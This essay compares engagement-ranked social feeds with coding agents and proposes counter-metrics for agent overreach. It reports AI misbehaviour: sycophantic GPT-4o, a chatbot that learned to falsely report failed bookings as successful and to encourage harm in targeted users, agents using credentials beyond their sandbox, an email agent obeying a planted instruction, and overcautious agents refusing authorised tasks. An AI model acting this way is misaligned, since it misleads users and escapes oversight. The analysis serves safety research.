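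People on chronological feeds spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But on both platforms they also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, which Cunningham and colleagues say increased by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram.

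That increase could occur even if engagement ranking promotes bad content, partly because Facebook's normal feed didn't rank by engagement alone. Its ranking also included terms that pushed low-quality material down, and switching to a chronological feed removed them. Meta, which owns both platforms, also made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed during the study. The study therefore compared the chronological feed with an unusually cautious version of the ranking, and provides less evidence about a feed that ranked only by engagement.

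Turning a ranking off may also have a different effect from turning it on. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested both in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American X users to the ranked or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among the roughly 3,800 who had started on the ranked feed, switching it off made no significant difference to their political attitudes, much as on Facebook and Instagram.

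Among the roughly 1,200 users who had started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed made opinions on policy and current events more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, these users were 5.5 percentage points more likely to regard the criminal investigations into Donald Trump as unacceptable. Polarisation didn't change in either group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the ranking was turned off. If the same thing happened on Facebook, turning off the ranking for three months would not have undone the effects of years of use. But the researchers can't fully rule out that people who choose a chronological feed also react differently from people who accept the default. It is also unclear whether a success metric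 caused the shift. X's ranking gave more prominence to conservative posts, which could reflect what its users engage with or what its owner prefers.

Neither experiment found an effect on polarisation, but a more targeted one did. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts on X that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved them within people's feeds. Over ten days, this changed how the 1,256 participants felt about the other political side. Milli and colleagues add that moving such posts down did not reduce how often people liked or shared posts. Replacing an entire ranking changes many things at once, and their effects may cancel out.

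Experiments on individual users also miss how a ranking changes what people post. If creators write angrier posts because those posts reach more people, users on chronological feeds will see them too. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2019 of popular American pages and groups for Christians, African Americans and Native Americans. Administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and North Macedonia, ran a substantial share of them, and their main tactic was to copy and repost material that had already drawn a lot of engagement. The null result from 2020 is therefore good evidence that changing one person's feed for three months does little to that person's politics, but much weaker evidence about how engagement ranking affects a whole society.

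### How a longer session can be worth less

People sometimes spend an hour on a site and regret it. A common explanation is that the company profits at their expense. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show that this can also happen when a company wants only to make its users happy, if it assumes that what people do is what they want to do.

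They compare such a company to a party host who helpfully refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps, although the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been right. The host can't tell from the empty bowl alone whether the guest wants more.

In the model, a user views items one after another, and an impulsive side and a reflective side determine whether they continue. The impulsive side reacts only to the current item. With probability p, the item triggers it and the user automatically views the next one. The reflective side considers whether staying is worthwhile. After each item, it remains interested with probability q. While it is interested, each item is worth v on average. For each item viewed, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have been doing.

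A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective side is interested, the user views 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After it loses interest, the impulsive side keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding the two gives

expected items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

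If the second result would be negative, the reflective side decides not to visit at all. The table gives examples with v = 1.5 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 5 |
| Stays interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | 14 | 7 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.85 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

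The company can't tell from session length alone whether it has made its content more interesting or harder to put down, since the user views 14 items either way. If it keeps increasing p, sessions grow to about 15 items, when a visit is worth nothing to the user, and then the user abruptly quits.

Content that is harder to put down may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always bad for the user. Suppose v rises by the same amount as p. The value to the user then peaks at 9.7, with sessions of about 12 items. Sessions can grow to about 24 items, but by then the value has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to the user's value only until sessions reach about 12 items.

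The model shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. It also assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth and stay away when it isn't worth it. People who underestimate how long they will scroll may keep coming back even when visits aren't worth it, and then the company wouldn't see the problem even in retention. When users do predict well, retention is more informative than session length, because the user's reflective side decides whether to visit. But retention may be late to reflect a drop in value, since in the model a user returns just as reliably for a visit worth 1 as for one worth 7.

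### Ranking by quality and survey answers

Companies have tried to correct for this by adding information that doesn't come from engagement, such as quality scores that human raters or software give to a post regardless of who is viewing it. Many workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that posts with higher predicted engagement are often lower in quality. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the site allows, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

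Ranking by quality can lower engagement at first and raise it later. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer quality terms, which mainly meant weaker penalties for clickbait and for pages full of ads. After a month these users were more active by most measures, viewing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else. YouTube did the reverse and demoted videos it classed as "trashy". Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of a comparison group.

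Companies typically decide whether to launch a change after an experiment lasting one or two weeks. If they had judged by activity over such a short period, Facebook would probably have removed its clickbait penalties and YouTube would have stopped demoting trashy videos, and both would have been worse off. A company can therefore harm its own retention by optimising a short-term proxy for it. These two cases come from leaked documents and published accounts by insiders, and nobody knows how many similar trials showed no later recovery in activity.

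Surveys about individual posts are the other main addition. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used them, with questions such as whether a post was worth the user's time. One platform reported a correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. Even weak predictions can help when a system applies them to billions of posts. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

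The evidence that surveys improve retention is weaker. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but not every survey did, and the result depended on the survey's wording and how the platform defined retention. Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on this, although their abstract states without qualification that such surveys can increase retention. Milli and colleagues cite the same workshop for the claim, so they are not a second source. Most of the industry authors work for platforms that have an interest in the claim being true, but they also have access to experiments that outsiders never see.

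A company can also try different wordings of a survey question until it finds an innocuous one whose answers justify demoting content it already wanted to demote. Former employees claim that Facebook picked the question "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

Asking people about their lives in general is less useful for choosing between versions of a feed, because even large changes to a ranking usually move well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations within six months. By conventional standards, an A/B test needs about 6,300 answers from each group to detect a difference of 0.05, and about 157,000 to detect one of 0.01. Narrower questions work better. One platform found that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but had quite a hard time raising general well-being.

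A company could instead let users adjust the ranking themselves. On most platforms, only a few per cent of people ever use any such control other than choosing whom to follow. Those few users' choices still help the company identify low-quality posts. When Facebook trained a model on small signs of dislike, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post, and added it to the ranking, inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. But low use doesn't show that people are content with the default settings. An internal Meta document from 2021 found that 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn that setting on, while 35% kept them hidden when it was on by default.

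## Does the recommender experience carry over to coding agents?

Like a feed, a chatbot has a huge audience whose reactions its maker can count, but it produces something new, as a coding agent does, instead of choosing among other people's posts. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then withdrew it within days because it was too flattering and agreeable.

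### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to flatter its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial separately, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It called this an early assessment and published no test of the same update without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

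The update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so the testers had no measurements to support their impressions. The company released the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later called that the wrong decision.

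Users complained right away. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, three days after the release. It promised to block future launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted focusing too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

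### How much return visits counted

OpenAI's account mentions "usage patterns" only in passing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give them a larger role in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure by that April. Engineers built many candidate updates and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, one update, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going, but the company gave the metrics more weight.

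OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This is consistent with the employees' account, because people return to useful products but also returned to HH.

Here a success metric influenced a launch, and the launch changed how the product behaved, which is close to the kind of evidence missing for coding agents. But OpenAI then withdrew the version because people disliked it, even though it had raised return visits. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which flattered users less, though some found it cold. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire GPT-4o altogether in February 2026, despite protests from the 0.1% of users who still used it every day.

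But the commercial pressure continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo with a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

### Training on simulated users

Months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that such training could have much worse results. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

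One of their chatbots tried to book travel with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another model to filter such conversations out of the training data, the chatbot stopped lying but started talking users out of their trips. This experiment is the most relevant to coding agents, because their users also see a report of the work and may never look at the commands behind it.

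In a simulated therapy setting, the researchers made only 2% of the users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from details of their background and encouraged them in harmful behaviour such as taking drugs, while giving everyone else sound advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change. Because the researchers designed those users to reward bad behaviour, the experiment shows that training on such ratings can produce this targeting, but it doesn't measure how often real people give them.

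There is now some evidence from real users. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with Claude that had "disempowerment potential", meaning roughly that the conversations risked distorting what a user believed, valued or did. But people rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better answer at the same point.

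Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, asked what happens when a model can't tell which users want flattery. They trained a model on the emotional reactions of simulated users, some of whom privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. Then they tested it on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault in a dispute. Each time the share of validation-seekers in training rose by ten percentage points, the model absolved three to four percentage points more of the posters whom other Reddit users had judged at fault. Asking to be told if they were wrong gave users no measurable protection; the increase was 11 points for those who asked and 13 points for those who made no request. When the model could see each user's goal during training, it mostly singled out the validation-seekers for flattery, much as in the earlier study.

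Users of coding agents also differ. Some want the agent to get on with the job, and others want it to check with them first. Training on their combined reactions might make the agent check less with everyone, but nobody appears to have tested this. Coding agents have responded much better to explicit limits than this chatbot did to requests for honesty.

Ratings can discourage questions in a more mundane way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tuned character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger for engagement. It reports that users seldom gave a thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and usually waited to rate the final answer. A model trained to predict thumbs-up therefore scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Partly for this reason, Meta did not use these predictions directly as a reward. Composer's reward had the opposite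 flaw and produced too many questions.

### What the companies write about engagement

Both OpenAI and Anthropic reject engagement as a goal, at least in the sense of holding people's attention. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company doesn't judge success by time spent or clicks, and cares more about whether people did what they came to do. OpenAI also says that its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, commits it to optimising answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

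Anthropic is warier of return visits as a measure of success. Its *Claude is a space to think*, which explains why Claude carries no advertising, argues that neither the time users spend with Claude nor how often they return necessarily reflects how helpful it has been. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which guides Claude's training, says that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. It also says that Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous, and point out other bugs it notices without necessarily fixing them. Even so, the later Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes fixed nearby code without being asked.

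These commitments address the criticism of social media but do little about the risk with coding agents. An agent that never stops to ask a question takes up less of its user's time. OpenAI writes that less time in the product is often "a sign it worked", giving the example of an agent that completes errands while the user is elsewhere. By that standard, even a useful question counts against the agent.

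OpenAI now recommends that business customers use a measure even closer to a count of finished tasks. *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026) proposes judging AI by "work accomplished" instead of seats bought or active users, and comparing the value of that work with its cost, including human review. Including review is sound accounting, since a model with a low price can be expensive to use if it needs constant correction. But a customer who follows the scorecard closely will count every hour of checking as an expense without counting the accidents that checking prevented.

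### Feeds and agents compared

The experience with feeds is too pessimistic a guide to the quality of finished code, because a programmer can judge an agent's code far better than a viewer can judge a feed. The programmer can run tests, and a bug usually causes problems later for the person who accepted it, whereas someone who believes a false health claim may never find out that it was false.

The recommender experience is more relevant to how the agent did the work. In autumn 2025 users complained publicly that Codex was getting worse, but OpenAI's main product metrics did not immediately show a decline. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) recounts how the Codex team made it easier to report problems and traced the reports to individual sessions. The team found no single large fault, but learned that when an edit failed, the agent sometimes deleted the file and created it again,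 which could go wrong if interrupted halfway. The team also modelled hourly retention against details such as hardware and software version, and the results supported removing some older machines. Retention was useful for finding a fault that made the product slightly worse for many people, but users' written reports revealed that the agent was deleting files.

Users' judgement may also be getting worse on average. The Next Web cites OpenAI's figure that Codex use among non-developers grew 137-fold. Many of them presumably can't read the code or the commands.

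The strongest reason to doubt the analogy is that advertisers fund most feeds, while customers pay for coding agents. Advertisers buy attention, so a company can let a feed get worse as long as people keep looking. PocketOS paid for a coding agent and lost its data, and it could switch to a competitor. But the lost records were about PocketOS's customers, who had no say in what the agent could reach. If an agent reads a web shop's order history without permission, the shoppers will probably never know, and the shop may not either.

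Coding agents also cause harm much less often than feeds do. Feeds affect people slightly but constantly, which is why Facebook could detect the effect of changing the weight on angry reactions. Suppose a coding agent causes a million-dollar loss once in every million tasks, and each business customer delegates 6,000 tasks a year. The expected loss is $6,000 per customer per year, enough to justify paying much more for a safer product. Yet only about 0.6% of customers would suffer a loss in any year. If a rival's agent were half as dangerous, about 0.3% of its customers would, and hardly any customer could tell the two agents apart from experience. The rarity of losses means that most people are safe, but it also makes it harder for the market to correct the problem.

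A single error by a coding agent can do more damage than one by a feed, because an agent's command takes effect immediately, while people still decide whether to watch or believe a video the feed selects. But a company can confine an agent to one folder and keep backups, and there is no similar way to protect or restore a user's political opinions. Feeds also did much of their harm through creators, who learned what the ranking rewarded and made more of it. Coding agents have no such suppliers, although they can learn bad strategies in training without them, as the booking chatbot did.

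Success metrics leave out both a coding agent's overreach and a feed user's regret, but overreach is easier to measure. Platforms have struggled to define time well spent, and they predict people's survey answers poorly. It is fairly clear whether an agent used a credential from outside its sandbox, and Anthropic measured this behaviour and then greatly reduced it. Even in social chat, Meta's annotators marked violations of a character's instructions while rating how engaging the answers were, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8% between the second and eighth versions. Companies that sell coding agents have less excuse for ignoring overreach than social media companies had for ignoring regret. Overreach is still difficult to judge when only the user knows what they meant to authorise.

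### Can paying customers keep agents in check?

The optimistic view is that professional customers will hold coding agents to standards that advertisers never set for feeds. These customers pay large bills, employ people who can inspect the work, and can switch to a competing vendor. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) reports that companies increasingly send work to cheaper models and demand clearer returns. Buyers who watch costs that closely should also notice when an agent breaks things.

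Sellers have acted as if this were true. Replit separated its customers' live and development databases after one public disaster. Anthropic made auto mode the default in August 2026 but left it opt-in for Enterprise customers, perhaps because large companies dislike having their security settings changed for them. OpenAI withdrew a flattering chatbot within days because users complained, so a seller of coding agents should move at least as fast when businesses lose data.

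Pessimists accept all this, but they note that even the exception for Enterprise customers didn't last, and they point to what customers can't see. Most customers will never have a serious loss. Those who do may be unable to tell a dangerous product from bad luck, and people outside the company have no contract to cancel. The discipline depends on customers looking closely, but when an agent is mostly reliable, every uneventful month makes checking look more like a waste of money. Anthropic's testers grew less careful within a single session, and a business under pressure to cut the cost of review could do the same over years.

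The optimistic view seems right about broken code and deleted databases, which hurt the customer and are hard to miss. The pessimistic view is more convincing for unauthorised access that leaves no visible damage. The precedents differ mainly in who noticed the problem. Users could easily see ChatGPT's flattery, and OpenAI began to reverse it within three days. Facebook's employees had to find the effects of the angry reaction in internal data, and the company took years to cut the reaction's weight to zero.

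## Which measurements would count against overreach, and would companies use them?

Customers seldom notice unauthorised access, so a company that wants to prevent it has to look for it and be willing to hold back a version because of what it finds, even if that version finishes more tasks.

In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove of the chipmaker Intel advised managers to pair indicators so that one measures an effect and the other measures its unwanted side effect. If a company judges a manager only on keeping inventory low, the factory may run out of parts, so the company should count shortages too. A measurement of overreach would serve as the same kind of check, or counter-metric, on a coding agent's count of finished tasks.

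A common rule for A/B tests is to launch a new version if the main metric rises and no guardrail metric gets significantly worse. Small tests seldom detect increases in rare harms, so this rule often allows them. Suppose a company tries two versions of an agent in 1,000 sessions each. That is enough to detect a rise in completed tasks from 60% to 66%, but if harmful actions also rise from 1 to 3 per 1,000 sessions, the new version will usually pass. A stricter rule would require the company to show that harmful actions haven't risen by more than a set amount. This test would be too small to show that, so the company would have to keep testing before launch.

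### Harmful actions, weighted by severity

The most direct counter-metric is a rate:

weighted harm per 1,000 sessions = 1,000 × (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ) / N.

Here N is the number of sessions, k is the number of harmful actions nobody requested, and each w is the severity of one of those actions.

The choice of severity weights can change which of two agents looks safer. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a method for testing the systems that decide which actions an agent may take, uses weights of 1, 3, 9 and 27. A weight of 1 is for something like an unneeded read of the user's own files, and 27 is for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for low, medium and high severity. If in 1,000 sessions one agent takes ten of the mildest harmful actions and another takes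 one of the worst, the first looks safer with the *Ajar* weights, scoring 10 against 27, but less safe with the other weights, scoring 2.5 against 1.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over 24 months, using twelve metrics for consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their safety score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

They leave the safety score out of their overall average because an average can hide a rare disaster, but the safety score is itself an average. An agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that commits a minor violation in 4%. A company would therefore need to count the most severe actions separately, whatever weights it chose.

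Over those 24 months, accuracy rose a lot but overall reliability improved only slightly. The most recent leading models broke the rules much less often than older ones, which suggests that agents can finish more work without behaving worse. This evidence is indirect for coding agents because the safety analysis used 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. It also relied on a language model to judge violations.

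The two largest sellers have both graded harm by severity in some form. Anthropic did so for flagged Claude Code sessions, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that an OpenAI monitor raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, in tens of millions of internal coding sessions. A rate based on such alerts leaves out any overreach the monitor doesn't detect. It also depends on someone deciding what the user had authorised, and it counts a two-minute session the same as an overnight run.

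### Permissions that nobody needed

A company can measure excess access before anything goes wrong. The simplest way is to compare what an agent can reach with what it has used:

unused share = permissions granted but never used / permissions granted.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that a user connects to GitHub with an older type of access token. The user asks for a summary of the open issues in one project, which takes two read-only tools. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every project the user can access. The task leaves 95% of these tools unused, even without counting the other projects. A narrower token would fix this, but the next task might be to repair a failing build, which the assistant couldn't do without permission to write code.

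Companies already measure unused permissions for people and ordinary software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's finding that accounts on cloud services used only 1% of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* found that employees used 4% of their permissions over 90 days, though Oso sells permission-management software and so benefits from reporting low use. None of these figures describes coding agents, but an agent that works through a developer's account will often inherit that developer's unused permissions.

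The unused share has a serious defect as a counter-metric for overreach, because overreach lowers it and so makes it look better. When the agent fixing the web shop's discount finds the live database password and uses it, an unused permission becomes a used one. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 models chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Usage logs would record the permissions for those tools as used, and a company might conclude that the agent needed them.

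The unused share also ignores how long each permission stays open. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a measure that includes time:

excess access = e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T,

where e₁ is the number of permissions open at the first step that the step doesn't need, e₂ is the same for the second step, and so on to the last step, T. Consider an agent that reads a file, changes a setting and sends a message, using one permission for each. It uses all three, so the unused share is zero. But if all three stay open throughout, two are unnecessary at every step, and the excess is 6. If each one opens when the agent first needs it and then stays open, the excess is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. If each one closes after its step, the excess is zero.

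Yu and colleagues also tried this on an email agent running a small language model. After sending a legitimate message, the agent received a planted instruction to send another to an outsider. The second message went out in all nine runs where the permission to send was still open, and in none of the three where it had expired. The agent finished its legitimate work every time. This was one simulated task, and the researchers told the system in advance what each step would need. A company would have to predict those needs while the agent worked, and wrong predictions would either leave access open or block the job.

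### Pauses that were warranted

Counting an agent's questions can't show whether it asks too many or too few. Two ratios can:

precision = warranted pauses / all pauses

recall = warranted pauses / occasions that called for a pause.

An agent that asks "Shall I continue?" after every step has high recall but low precision. If it asks only when the need is as obvious as choosing which of two customer tables to delete, its precision is high but its recall is probably low.

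Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian measured something close to this with 144 simulated scenarios about personnel records and server management. In 120 of them, the agent was supposed to pause because it lacked information, couldn't confirm a system's state or didn't have approval. For example, one request was to give Sarah a $500 bonus, but the company had two Sarahs. In the other 24, the user had supplied whatever was missing, and the agent was supposed to go ahead.

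Seven models worked under three conditions. The baseline prompt told them to work efficiently and not to delay. A second prompt asked them to avoid guessing and to confirm that users wanted sensitive operations. In the third condition, a checkpoint outside the model inspected each action before it happened. The checkpoint looked for missing details, tested whether the system was in the expected state, and had a separate model judge whether the user had approved the action. The table gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of authorised tasks carried out, for four of the models.

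| Model | Baseline | Cautious prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% / 79.2% | 83.3% / 4.2% | 90.0% / 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% / 91.7% | 63.3% / 83.3% | 87.5% / 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7% / 29.2% | 75.8% / 8.3% | 90.0% / 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% / 45.8% | 81.7% / 62.5% | 90.8% / 91.7% |

With the checkpoint, all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of hazardous actions and carried out between 75% and 92% of authorised tasks. A company needs both numbers because the blocking rate alone can mislead. The cautious prompt raised GPT-4o's blocking rate by 30 percentage points, but GPT-4o then carried out only one of the 24 authorised tasks.

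The usability figures are uncertain. Each of the 24 authorised scenarios is worth about four percentage points, so a result of 22 out of 24 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 74% to 98%. That range is too narrow, because most of the scenarios are paraphrases, apparently of only four originals. The checkpoint condition also included an instruction to go ahead once a user had confirmed, which may explain part of the improvement over the cautious prompt.

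The blocking figures may be too low. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian attribute the remaining failures to agents that declined on their own before the checkpoint had anything to inspect. If so, some of the recorded failures did no harm.

A high blocking rate doesn't guarantee good precision in ordinary work. Five sixths of the test scenarios called for a pause, but most of a coding agent's actions are harmless. If 10 actions in 1,000 called for a pause, GPT-4o with the checkpoint would pause correctly before 9 of them, based on its test results. It would also pause before about 82 of the 990 harmless actions, assuming that every authorised task it failed to carry out in the test was a needless pause. Only about one pause in ten would be warranted.

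Recall is harder to measure than precision in a real product. The company can ask users whether a pause was useful, but to find the pauses an agent should have made and didn't, someone has to examine a sample of the actions it took without asking.

### What users undo, repair and review

Software can log the actions that users reverse:

undo rate = actions undone by users / actions taken.

Sellers of coding agents do not appear to publish undo rates. Cursor's measure of how much code users keep is the nearest equivalent, but it covers only edits. An undo rate also counts the worst harms as successes, since nobody can undo the deletion of a database that has no backup. And it assumes that users can recognise a bad action. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring that ability by how often users judge an agent's work correctly. If users often misjudge it, a low undo rate is weak evidence that the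 agent acted well.

Faults that users miss at first may surface later as repairs:

rework rate = merged pull requests that need a fix within 30 days / merged pull requests.

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed pull requests in popular open-source projects, using a language model and human checkers to decide whether a later change repaired an earlier one. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 4.5% needed a repair within 30 days. The odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high as for human pull requests in the same projects (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39). The data end in July 2025, so they describe much older agents than those now on sale.

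*Measuring collaboration quality with coding agents* (2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, warns that counts of finished tasks and lines of code focus too heavily on speed. Thoughtworks recommends tracking rework, failed builds, the burden of review and how often developers accept an agent's first attempt. These measures are good for judging whether the code works, but none of them would register unauthorised access.

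The last candidate concerns the people who are supposed to check:

unreviewed share = merged pull requests with no human reviewer / merged pull requests.

Estimates of the share of merged agent pull requests that had no human reviewer differ widely for 2026. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026), an index of coding agents' public activity on GitHub, put it at 54.5% of 268 between 16 July and 14 August, in projects that belong to organisations or have at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026), an earlier count, put it at 44.3% of 230 for May and June. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the same as for pull requests by humans.

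The studies cover different projects and probably define "reviewer" differently. Amplifying doesn't count a pull request's author as a reviewer, so a pull request can count as unreviewed even if a developer ran the agent from a personal account and read all its code before merging. Agarwal and colleagues found that 40.1% of agent pull requests were examined only by the person who had started the agent. Agents' work received more independent review than human work if that person counted as an independent reviewer, and less if not. The increase between Amplifying's two counts is also weak evidence of a trend, since the samples are small and the mix of agents may have changed.

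Counting reviews without checking who wrote them would be even worse. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that, of the agent pull requests that received a review, 57.63% were reviewed only by other agents and 8.08% only by humans. A company could report that most of its agent's work gets reviewed even if no person has looked at much of it. Human reviewers also usually see only the proposed code, not the commands the agent ran to produce it.

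### When one harm costs 30 finished tasks

Suppose that a larger test confirms the results in the A/B test above. In every 1,000 sessions, the new version finishes 60 more tasks and takes two more harmful actions. If one harmful action costs as much as c finished tasks are worth, launching the new version pays only if

60 − 2c > 0, which is the same as c < 30.

The calculation requires an estimate of c, and the typical harm is a bad guide to it. Suppose that 99 out of 100 harmful actions each wipe out the value of 5 finished tasks, because the user loses a few hours of work, and that the other one wipes out the value of 10,000, because it destroys a business's records. A company that looks at typical cases will set c at 5 and launch. The average loss is about 105, so the launch destroys value equal to about 150 finished tasks in every 1,000 sessions. The company may not see this in its data,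 because a test that records only a few harmful actions probably won't include the disastrous kind.

The seller sets c, if only implicitly, when it decides what to launch. Other people bear most of the harm. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research showing that the terms of service for coding agents consistently make the user legally responsible for the code. The seller still loses some money when customers cancel or its reputation suffers. If it counts the full value of every finished task but bears only a fifth of the loss from each harm, it will set c at 21 and launch, even though customers and the people whose data they hold would be better off if it didn't.

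A seller in this position still has good reason to improve the new version. Suppose adding a pause before irreversible actions loses 10 of the 60 extra tasks and prevents one of the two extra harmful actions. The pause is worth adding if one harmful action outweighs 10 finished tasks, so even the seller who weighs it as equal to 21 should add it. Much of the benefit of a counter-metric may come from improvements like this, which a company will look for only if it knows where the harm occurs.

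Customers could also decide how much each permission counts against an agent's budget. Under the system that Parkinson and colleagues propose, an agent starts with little access and a limited budget, which it uses up for as long as it holds extra permissions. The planning model receives the amount each option would use before choosing. As an illustration, permission to write would count three times as much as permission to read, and permission to administer a system nine times as much.

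The agent would also use up its budget faster as it came closer to combining three things: private data, content from untrusted sources, and a way to change outside systems or send information out. It could never combine all three in one session. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that an agent has no reason of its own to save its budget, so software outside the model would enforce the limit. They have not yet tested how well this works.

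### Improving the numbers without improving the agent

A counter-metric is also a proxy, so Goodhart's law applies once a company sets a target for it. Rabanser and colleagues warn that optimising reliability scores could create a false sense of security. For each measure, the table lists an easy way to improve the score without reducing overreach, and another measurement that would reveal that this had happened.

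| Measure | Cheap way to improve it | What would reveal this |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted harm per 1,000 sessions | Split long jobs into many short sessions | Harm per hour of agent work |
| Unused permissions | Have the agent use permissions it doesn't need | Permissions open at steps that don't need them |
| Recall of pauses | Pause before every action | Precision of pauses |
| Precision of pauses | Pause only in the most obvious cases | Recall of pauses |
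| Undo rate | Make the undo button hard to find | Complaints and requests for help |
| Rework rate | Include the fix in a change labelled as a new feature | All later edits to the same code |
| Unreviewed share | Have people click "approve" without reading | Share of planted faults that reviewers catch |

Sharma and colleagues build this kind of pairing into their scores. They offer a permission system a set of possible actions, some of which the task needs, and calculate

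leakage = total weight of unneeded actions allowed / total weight of unneeded actions offered

sufficiency = needed actions allowed / needed actions offered.

A system can't score well on both leakage and sufficiency by blocking everything or allowing everything. Blocking everything prevents leakage but reduces sufficiency to zero, while allowing everything gives perfect sufficiency but the worst possible leakage.

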